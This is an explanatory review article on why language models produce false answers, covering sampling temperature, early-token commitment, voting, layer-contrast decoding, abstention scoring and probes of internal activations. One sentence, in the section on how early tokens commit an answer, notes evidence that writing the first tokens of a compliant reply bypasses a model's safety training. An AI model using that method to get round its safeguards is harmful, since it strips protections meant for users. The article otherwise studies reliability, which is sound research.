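In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives the correct beginnings "Saint", "C" and "St" probabilities of 24.4%, 13.1% and 11.5%, and P_mass is about 50%. But the most probable single token is "Mos", at 31.2%, so greedy decoding begins a wrong answer. A random draw would pick a correct beginning about half the time. Lowering the temperature makes a correct beginning less likely. Among these four tokens, the correct beginnings have 61% of the probability at a temperature of 1, 48% at 0.5 and none under greedy decoding.

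Yeom and colleagues then tested nine tuned Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using greedy decoding. They call a wrong answer a "commitment failure" if P_mass was at least 0.2 when the model began it. The last column counts only the failures whose first token could not begin a correct answer, as with "Mos".

| Tuned model | Wrong answers | P_mass of at least 0.2 | Same, with a wrong first token |
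|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

Yeom and colleagues interpret the third column as the share of false answers for which the model gave the right answer substantial probability. The values in that column also rise with model size at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. But P_mass measures the probability of a correct first token, which can be far higher than the probability of the full correct answer.

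In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model wrote a correct first token and then continued with something else. When the answer was Adam Smith, for example, a model wrote Adam Levine. Suppose "Adam" has a probability of 60%, and "Smith" has a probability of 10% after "Adam". P_mass is then 60%, but the probability of "Adam Smith" is only 6%. The high P_mass may show only that many names start with Adam. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish probability that belongs to the correct answer from probability that belongs to other answers with the same first token.

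Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. In the largest tuned models, about 80% of the answers that began correctly but were then marked wrong matched an accepted name for at least two tokens. One of the paper's examples is "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington. Yeom and colleagues scored answers by matching text, which can reject a correct answer if its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. Answers that begin like an accepted name are likely candidates for this mistake.

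Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested more directly whether the right first token leads to the right answer, and found that it usually does not. They took PopQA questions that eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had answered incorrectly. At the first step, they changed the network's final activations so that the right first token got as much support as in the model's typical correct answers. The models then produced that token in 83 to 92% of these cases, but the complete answer was right in only 30 to 38%. The edit requires knowing the answer, so it can't be used to fix wrong answers in practice.

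The cases with a wrong first token, which make up 3 to 10% of the wrong answers, avoid most of this problem. Even these seldom resemble the cathedral example in large models. In the two largest tuned models, a single token usually held 99% or more of P_mass, so the right answer's probability was hardly divided among first tokens. The wrong token was typically 1.45 times as probable as all the correct first tokens together in Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.65 times in Qwen2.5-72B. Both models therefore typically gave more probability to the wrong answer, although they left considerable probability on the right one.

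Yeom and colleagues also tested a sampler that groups the 50 most probable tokens by answer and picks the best group. This corrected 2.4% of these cases (about four answers) for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8% (about two) for Qwen2.5-72B. For the corresponding base models, it corrected 5.7% and 6.7%. Splitting probability among first tokens therefore explains almost none of the errors that large tuned models make on short questions.

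Drawing the first token at random could correct the answer in some of the other cases, but it would spoil more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, 128 wrong answers had a wrong first token and an average P_mass of about 0.26, so a random first token would be correct in about 33 of them. The model also gave 840 right answers with a P_mass of at least 0.2, averaging about 0.79, and a random first token would spoil about 176 of those.

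The paper's results for full-sentence answers contradict each other, so its short answers are better evidence. In the main text, P_mass averages 0.77 at the decisive step of Qwen3.5-9B's false full-sentence answers, but an appendix describes false answers from the same model with essentially no probability on the right answer at any step.

### Guesses that look consistent

When no answer has a high probability, lowering the temperature mainly changes how often the model repeats the same guess. Suppose a model hasn't learned a person's birthday and its probabilities are calibrated. It gives one date 2%, perhaps because of a bias in its training text, and spreads the remaining 98% evenly over the other 364.

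| Temperature | Chance of the favored date | Chance that three attempts all give it | Chance that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 71% | 1.8% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Greedy decoding is a little more accurate, but it is still wrong 98 times in 100. It has a larger effect on whether repeated answers agree. If someone asks three times at a temperature of 1, the answers almost certainly differ, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday did. Under greedy decoding they are identical, just as they would be if the model knew the date. Pawar and colleagues similarly found that lower temperatures generally increased the share of questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning.

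This supports a different complaint from kingstnap's. When every date is a poor guess, the sampler doesn't cause the error, but a low temperature removes the variation that would have revealed the guess. The probabilities before temperature rescaling still show the doubt to anyone who can read them.

Choosing a better temperature left in place most of the answers that models fabricated when Roig asked about people and things missing from the documents. Even with the shortest documents and each model at its best temperature, the median model fabricated an answer to about a quarter of these questions, and the best model to 1.2%. Roig didn't measure the probabilities, so some of the fabrications may have been confident errors rather than guesses.

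### How an early token commits the rest

In a longer answer, one bad pick can lead to several false statements. If the sampler picks a false birth year for a biography, the network computes every later probability from a text that contains that year. A graduation date that fits the false year becomes more probable, even if the model would have given the true date after the true year. Suppose the model gets the birth year right 90% of the time. If it gets the graduation date right 90% of the time after a true birth year but only 10% after a false one, its overall accuracy on the graduation date is 82%.

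*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in long factual answers from Qwen3 models by splitting the answers into separate claims and checking each one. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71.

The ratio alone makes the largest model look worse than it is. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The largest model was more accurate in both cases, but its rate of unsupported claims rose more after an unsupported claim.

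Part of this pattern could arise without any commitment, because facts a model doesn't know may come one after another in the same answer. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by looking only at answers with both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This controls for the topic's overall difficulty but not for a difficult passage within it.

Chakrabarti got more direct evidence by changing the model's probabilities between one unsupported claim and the start of the next claim, at steps where they diverged strongly from a stronger model's. The change made the disagreement between the models vary less from token to token without changing its average. It prevented 21 to 60% of the unsupported claims that would otherwise have followed. So the tokens written just after a false claim affect the next claim. But the stronger model's probabilities may also have supplied knowledge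 that the weaker model lacked, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first error.

The effect also occurs under greedy decoding, so it doesn't require random sampling. Whichever decoding rule is used, a false token becomes part of the input once it is chosen.

The output distribution is less uncertain once the error is in the text. In Chakrabarti's data, the entropy rose at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first in each run. The 8-billion-parameter model made 1,448 of these follow-on claims and 650 first ones, so this signal was weaker for most of its unsupported claims. After a false birth year, a matching graduation date can be the natural continuation, and the model may give it a high probability.

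*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that a false beginning harms an answer more than a true beginning helps it. Its experiments compared true and false answers that a model gave to the same prompt. Copying activations from a false answer into a true one made the true answer false in 87.5% of cases, while copying them from a true answer into a false one corrected the false answer in only 33.3%. Control interventions had an effect in 10 to 13% of cases.

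How strongly the first tokens commit a model depends on what they contain. A second paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites evidence that writing the first few tokens of a compliant reply for a model is enough to bypass its safety training. In the paper's own tests on factual questions, a generic opening did not help, because it carried no information about the answer. The model can still choose between Saint Basil's and Moscow after an opening such as "The answer is", but not after "Mos".

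## Can a different decoding rule remove the false answers?

Even if the sampler causes few false answers, a different decoding rule might prevent some of the others. If the output distribution reflects both what a model has learned and how uncertain it is, a rule could search for the most probable answer, or withhold an answer when no answer is clearly more probable than the rest. The rules researchers have tried act on different kinds of error.

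| Decoding rule | Errors it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Truncating unlikely tokens | Unlucky draws |
| Majority vote, or adding up wordings | Unlucky draws, and misses where the right answer's probability is split |
| Withholding doubtful answers | Guesses |
| Comparing the network's layers | Falsehoods the model favors, if earlier layers contain a clue |

### Truncating unlikely tokens

Min-p sampling, a newer alternative to top-k and top-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.3, the cutoff for the river question is 0.3 × 58%, or about 17%, so only the Volga and the Danube remain.

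Min-p should help most at high temperatures. In the earlier example, the right token has 90%, a wrong one has 9%, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens share 1%. At a temperature of 2, the first two tokens have only 11% between them, so top-p with p = 0.9 keeps almost 9,000 irrelevant tokens. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes them all and leaves the right token with 76%. However, if the sampler truncates before applying the temperature, top-p removes the irrelevant tokens too.

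Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found no general advantage over older samplers. After they corrected for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons of the original study's human ratings. That comparison was of quality at a temperature of 3, against sampling without truncation. On grade-school math problems, min-p did no better than other samplers when each had the same number of settings to try. With a different prompt format, it scored higher for 2 of 12 models.

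These tests didn't measure factual errors, but truncation would probably prevent few of them. Even greedy decoding reduced GPT-OSS-120B's failures by only 1.4 percentage points. Truncation also doesn't remove confident errors, because it cuts only improbable tokens. When Huang and colleagues redrew answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral 7B's confident errors recurred without truncation and 67.8% with top-p at 0.9.

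### Voting over many answers

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers to the same question and returns the most frequent one. It compares only the final answers, so it can find an answer that the model reaches by many different lines of reasoning. With enough samples, it returns the answer the model is most likely to give, even if that answer is false.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 70% of them, each attempt has an 80% chance of being right, and on the other 30%, each has a 30% chance. A single attempt is right 65% of the time. A majority vote over a very large number of attempts gets the first group right and the second group wrong, so its accuracy is 70%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this limit for voters who share causes of error. It also shows that if the votes have a correlation of γ, their split varies at least as much as that of 1/γ independent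 votes. Here γ is 0.23, so by that measure even a thousand votes are worth only about four independent ones.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the gains and losses from voting on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, voting raised average accuracy from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 65.7% of the questions.

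The share of questions harmed makes voting look more harmful than it is. Qwen's vote was wrong about 63% of the time, and a question counts as harmed even if a single attempt would have been right only 5% of the time and the vote never is. Voting still helped slightly on average, but it can't correct a model's most common answer when that answer is wrong, which happens often on hard questions.

Althoubi compared the accuracy of one answer with that of a vote over eight, which cannot help when all eight are wrong. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and other models. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

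Giving confident answers more weight did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark that Althoubi tested. Bahuguna's data suggest why. When one of Qwen's answers disagreed with the majority, the model typically still gave its chosen letter over 700 million times the probability of the next-best letter. Qwen chose the letter after writing out its reasoning, which can make even a wrong answer look nearly certain. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) did find that filtering answers by confidence helped after reinforcement learning, but it hurt after another training method.

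A system could also let a second check overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the wrong answers such a check corrects separately from the right answers it spoils, because overall accuracy can hide both. This distinction mattered when Huang and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO to review its confident answers. The model withdrew almost all of them, eliminating 99.5% of the errors but keeping only 1.9% of the right answers.

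### Choosing a meaning instead of a wording

An ordinary vote doesn't work for free text, because answers with the same meaning rarely match word for word. A rule that counts such answers together can solve this problem. In the earlier example, it would combine "computer" and "PC" and prefer them to "typewriter", by 55% to 35%.

*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) groups answers using a sentence-embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The method takes the answers one at a time and adds each to the first group whose representative is similar enough, or starts a new group if none is. It then chooses between groups instead of single answers.

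Grouping samples by similarity needs a threshold for "similar enough". *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) points out that the spread of samples varies between prompts, so a fixed threshold can suit one prompt and fail on the next. For math, the paper's method compares only the final results, because two right solutions can have quite different working. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes minimum Bayes risk decoding, which needs no groups and returns the answer with the highest average similarity to the other samples.

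Similarity is an imperfect substitute for meaning. An embedding model may place "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" close together because they differ by only one word. These methods also have little to correct when large tuned models answer short factual questions, as Yeom and colleagues found with a similar sampler.

### Comparing layers

Voting and grouping can only find an answer that the model already favors. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes the probabilities themselves. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the idea that later layers add factual knowledge to the plausible guesses of earlier ones. At each token, the method takes four steps:

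1. It applies the output head to a set of earlier layers as well as to the last one.
2. It picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's.
3. It removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer, the same cutoff as min-p with a fraction of 0.1.
4. It divides each remaining token's probability in the last layer by its probability in the earlier layer, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

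Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Washington State. The last layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia, the right answer, 40%. The earlier layer also gave Seattle 50%, but gave Olympia only 10%. DoLa divides each last-layer probability by the earlier one, which gives 1 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia. It then rescales these ratios to add up to 100%, so Olympia gets 80%.

With DoLa, Llama 7B, a model from 2023, gave the right option the highest probability on 32.2% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 25.6%. The 65-billion-parameter version improved only from 30.8% to 31.1%, and the 33-billion-parameter version got slightly worse.

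DoLa has not generalized well. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models, using the best settings they found for each. On the same TruthfulQA measure, it raised the scores of the first Llama model and Pythia, made no difference to five models and lowered the scores of three, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. They also found that Chuang and colleagues had computed some scores without first turning DoLa's output into probabilities. Correcting this reduced Llama 7B's gain from 23 points to 11 on a measure that allows several right options.

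Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa fails because the probabilities of right and wrong answers start rising at the same layer. If Seattle and Olympia both had 1% in the earlier layer, their ratios would be 50 and 40, and DoLa would still choose Seattle. Huang and colleagues tried 24 settings of a similar method on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. Of the settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best fixed only four more answers than it spoiled.

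Newer versions change how the comparison works. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the network's attention to choose the earlier layer. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, describes a method that extrapolates the probabilities beyond the last layer. These changes can help only if some layer gives the right answer a higher probability than the other layers do, which is unlikely for a fact the model never learned.

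Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, report larger gains from a decoder that checks tokens and passages as it writes and rewrites the weak ones. The decoder raised Llama 3.1 8B's average word-overlap score from 28 to 51 on seven sets of questions, while the best alternative reached 35. However, the tasks mainly test answers drawn from supplied text, and the comparison leaves out DoLa.

Token-Guard's first check would also miss many confident errors. A token's score is 0.6 times its similarity to the preceding text, measured inside the network, plus 0.4 times its probability, and the token passes if the score is at least 0.4. A false token with a probability near 100% therefore passes if it is even slightly similar to the text. The later checks test for consistency with the text, but a wrong birthday can fit a biography as well as the right one.

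### When is an answer worth giving?

When the model has no good answer, the remaining option is to withhold it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability q of being right, its average score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

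The expected score for answering is positive only when q, the probability of being right, exceeds t, so the best policy is to answer only then. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6 (0.9 − 0.1 × 3). A random date for an unknown birthday loses almost 3 points on average. Under ordinary grading, t is 0 and wrong answers carry no penalty, so even a random date raises the expected score.

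### Penalties stated in the test

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing tests and stating the penalties in each question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might include the rule that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

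The usual way of grading models, by accuracy alone, can mislead. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. But when the prompt explained that only right answers counted and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple form of abstention on four leading models from late 2025 and earlier. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether the answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system replied "I don't know". The table gives the results on SimpleQA without a stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

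| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Per 100 questions, the check removed 3 to 13 right answers and 10 to 32 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses even 1 point, but the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. With stated penalties, the check improved scores at every penalty level. At a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The check can't catch an error that the model makes both times, which probably explains many of the remaining wrong answers.

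The abstention rule depends on calibrated probabilities, which is a serious objection to it. If only 70% of the answers to which a model assigns 90% probability are right, answering loses an average of 0.2 points at t = 0.75 instead of gaining 0.6. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are often overconfident in this way. Kalai and colleagues' results also support the objection. Their models generally declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

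This objection is stronger against using the rule in a product today than against using it in tests. Overconfident models lose points on a test with penalties, which gives developers a reason to improve calibration but doesn't show them how. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

### What abstention costs

A developer doesn't need calibrated probabilities to rank answers by confidence and withhold the least certain. Huang and colleagues measured the results for tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B, using only answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The table shows their accuracies and two other results derived from them.

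| Model | Answers withheld | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 17% | 30% | 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 26% | 42% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 14% | 37% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 22% | 52% | 82.0% |

About 62% of the first fifth of Mistral's answers to be withheld were right. Withholding them improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 points. For Qwen, the penalty must be more than about 1.1 points.

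A developer who treats an average token probability of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right would expect Mistral's answers to earn at least 0.8 points each at t = 0.75, and the rule would give all of them. But on the same data, those answers would lose 0.02 points each on average.

### How many confident errors can these methods remove?

Huang and colleagues also compared several remedies for confident errors, including cautious prompts, self-review, voting, DoLa and an entropy threshold. None removed more than 8.3% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. The 8.3% figure may overstate the effect, because a control run with ordinary greedy decoding also removed up to 3.7% of the errors.

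The ceiling is low partly because the requirement is strict. A looser entropy threshold removed 42% of Mistral's confident errors and kept 83.5% of its confident right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it removed 60% and kept 67%. But these tests used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and right answers are much more common in practice. In Huang and colleagues' main counts, Mistral gives about three confident right answers for every confident error, and Llama more than eight. At those ratios, the looser threshold would withhold about 1.2 right answers for every error it removed for Mistral, and about 4.6 for Llama.

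## Do the model's internal activations hold uncertainty that its output hides?

Rules based on the output probabilities remove few confident errors without also losing right answers. But the network computes many other numbers before it produces those probabilities, and some of them may distinguish a guess from a fact. An Astral Codex Ten post makes the stronger claim that a model knows it is guessing when it gives a false answer, because features related to deception become active inside it. If this were also true of confident errors, kingstnap's claim would need only a small change, since the model's ignorance would show in its activations but not in its output distribution.

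### What a probe reads

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To train a probe that detects errors, researchers save the model's activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and adjust the probe's weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probe's predictions fit the labels.

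Some information in the last layer may have no effect on the logits. Suppose the last layer has only two activations, a and b, and the head gives Sydney a logit of 3a and Canberra a logit of zero. The activation b is high whenever the question mentions something unfamiliar. With a = 1, Sydney gets 95% whether b is 0 or 5, but a probe that reads b could distinguish the two cases. Researchers call a fixed combination of activations, such as b, a direction.

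### Errors at the answer token

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested where in an answer a probe works best. They used base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, and let the models phrase their answers freely. Earlier probes had usually read the last token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that token has little to do with the capital, so the researchers used a language model to find the tokens that state the answer, here "Hartford", and probed those.

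The table gives AUROCs for the tuned models. Winobias tests whether stereotypes about jobs affect how a model interprets pronouns.

| Model and dataset | Best score from logits | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token | Probe, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, math | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
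| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, math | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer token did best every time, but on factual questions it beat the logit scores by only 4 points for Llama. The comparison also favors the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, while the logit scores involved no training.

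The probe at the end of the question uses activations from before the model has written anything, so it can estimate only how likely the model is to get the question right, not whether a particular answer is correct.

### Predicting disagreement from one answer

Probes can also predict how much a model's answers would vary. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, saved the activations from one greedy answer to each question, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They trained a probe to predict whether that entropy was high or low, so training didn't require an answer key. For short answers, the probe's AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The AUROC was only slightly lower when the probe used activations from the last token of the question rather than from the answer.

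As a check, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

This probe measures doubt that anyone can see by sampling ten answers, so the output does not hide it. The probe's main benefit is to save the computation that sampling requires. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss every self-consistent error, because those errors have zero entropy.

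### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model's uncertainty seems to depend partly on whether it recognizes the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

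Some features were active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. The same features showed this pattern for all four kinds of name.

They then changed the features to see whether the answers changed. When they added the unknown-name feature, the tuned Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often than normal. When they added the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

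The added features were about twice as large as the activations, so these results don't show how strongly the features act in ordinary use. Removing the direction is better evidence, because it shows that the model's normal refusals depend on that direction. The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, which suggests that tuning taught the model to decline using a signal it already had.

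In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known things inhibit that default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that false answers can result when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. A blog review of the paper gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of a name that might be familiar enough for this to happen. Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what goes on inside the model.

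In an error of this kind, the active features indicate familiarity and cause the model to answer, so the error doesn't fit the idea of hidden doubt.

### Facts the model encodes but rarely writes

A probe that detects errors may only be detecting doubt, since a model's activations can reflect doubt about a wrong answer even if the model never learned the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for knowledge by comparing different answers to the same question, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing hard questions. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher.

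Tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, 1,000 answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, and the right answer was added if it was missing. The answers were then scored by their probability, by P(True) and with a probe.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. BMW makes an engine called B58. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight.

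On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

Some of that 9% could be due to chance. All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of the questions. If each of those questions had 20 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right answer first on about 3% of all questions. With fewer wrong answers, chance would explain more of the 9%.

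The table gives the average accuracy of several ways to choose an answer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample the probe scores highest | 23.7% |
| Same, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 points. The larger gain, to 32%, required someone to supply the right answer first. In these cases, the model gives the right answer so little probability that 1,000 draws don't produce it, so the misses can't usefully be attributed to the sampler.

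### Neurons that set the sharpness

The sharpness of the output also depends on parts of the network that have little to do with which token leads. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which they found in the last layer of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and several other models. (A neuron here is a single unit in a layer, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations in proportion to its own value.)

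Before the head computes the logits, a normalization step divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to them. These neurons therefore increase the size of the activations without favoring any token.

Suppose the part of the activations that the head uses has a length of 10, and an entropy neuron adds 17.3 in a direction that the head doesn't use. The total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. The normalization then divides by twice as much, which halves every logit, as a sampler temperature of 2 would. In the river example, the Volga's probability would fall from 58% to 41%, but it would still be the most likely answer.

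To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test while holding the normalization's divisor constant. This greatly reduced the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

They also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model becomes confident in the copy because each token is easy to predict from the first version. When they stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the output distribution much flatter. In ordinary text, this neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

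Another group, called token frequency neurons, moves the model's output distribution toward or away from the overall frequency of each token in text. Models tend to fall back on those frequencies when they are uncertain.

A model can therefore become more or less confident without any change in its evidence for one answer over another. Tuning might raise confidence this way. Huang and colleagues found that confidence grows mostly in the late layers, but that doesn't show that entropy neurons cause this.

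### Confident errors resemble recall

False answers that the model gives with high probability are the hardest test of the idea that its activations hold hidden doubt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. For instance, a model may strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago. This association helps it answer many questions about Obama, but can also lead it to say he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu.

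The researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the final token, and measured how much the output distribution changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated. They called all other errors unassociated, such as a random city given as an unfamiliar person's birthplace. The table gives AUROCs for how well three scores separated each kind of error from right answers.

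| Score | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The probes picked up some information about associated errors that the probabilities lacked, but too little to detect those errors reliably. The probes worked well on unassociated errors, but the answer probability worked nearly as well.

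Part of the difference follows from how the study defined the groups. It selected associated errors because they depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do, so we should expect the activations to be similar. These errors made up about 16% of Llama's errors overall, but a larger share for well-known subjects.

Training a model to decline gave a similar result. After the researchers tuned Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined questions with associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When they tuned it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

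Orgad and colleagues found similar results when they drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict the pattern of those answers from the model's activations on a single greedy answer. The probes identified cases where the model gave more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but cases where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67. Tan and colleagues' probes were also worse at detecting errors that the model repeated across samples than errors that varied.

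So Astral Codex Ten's description fits scattered guesses much better than it fits confident, repeated errors. Scattered guesses are also the errors that repeated sampling would reveal.

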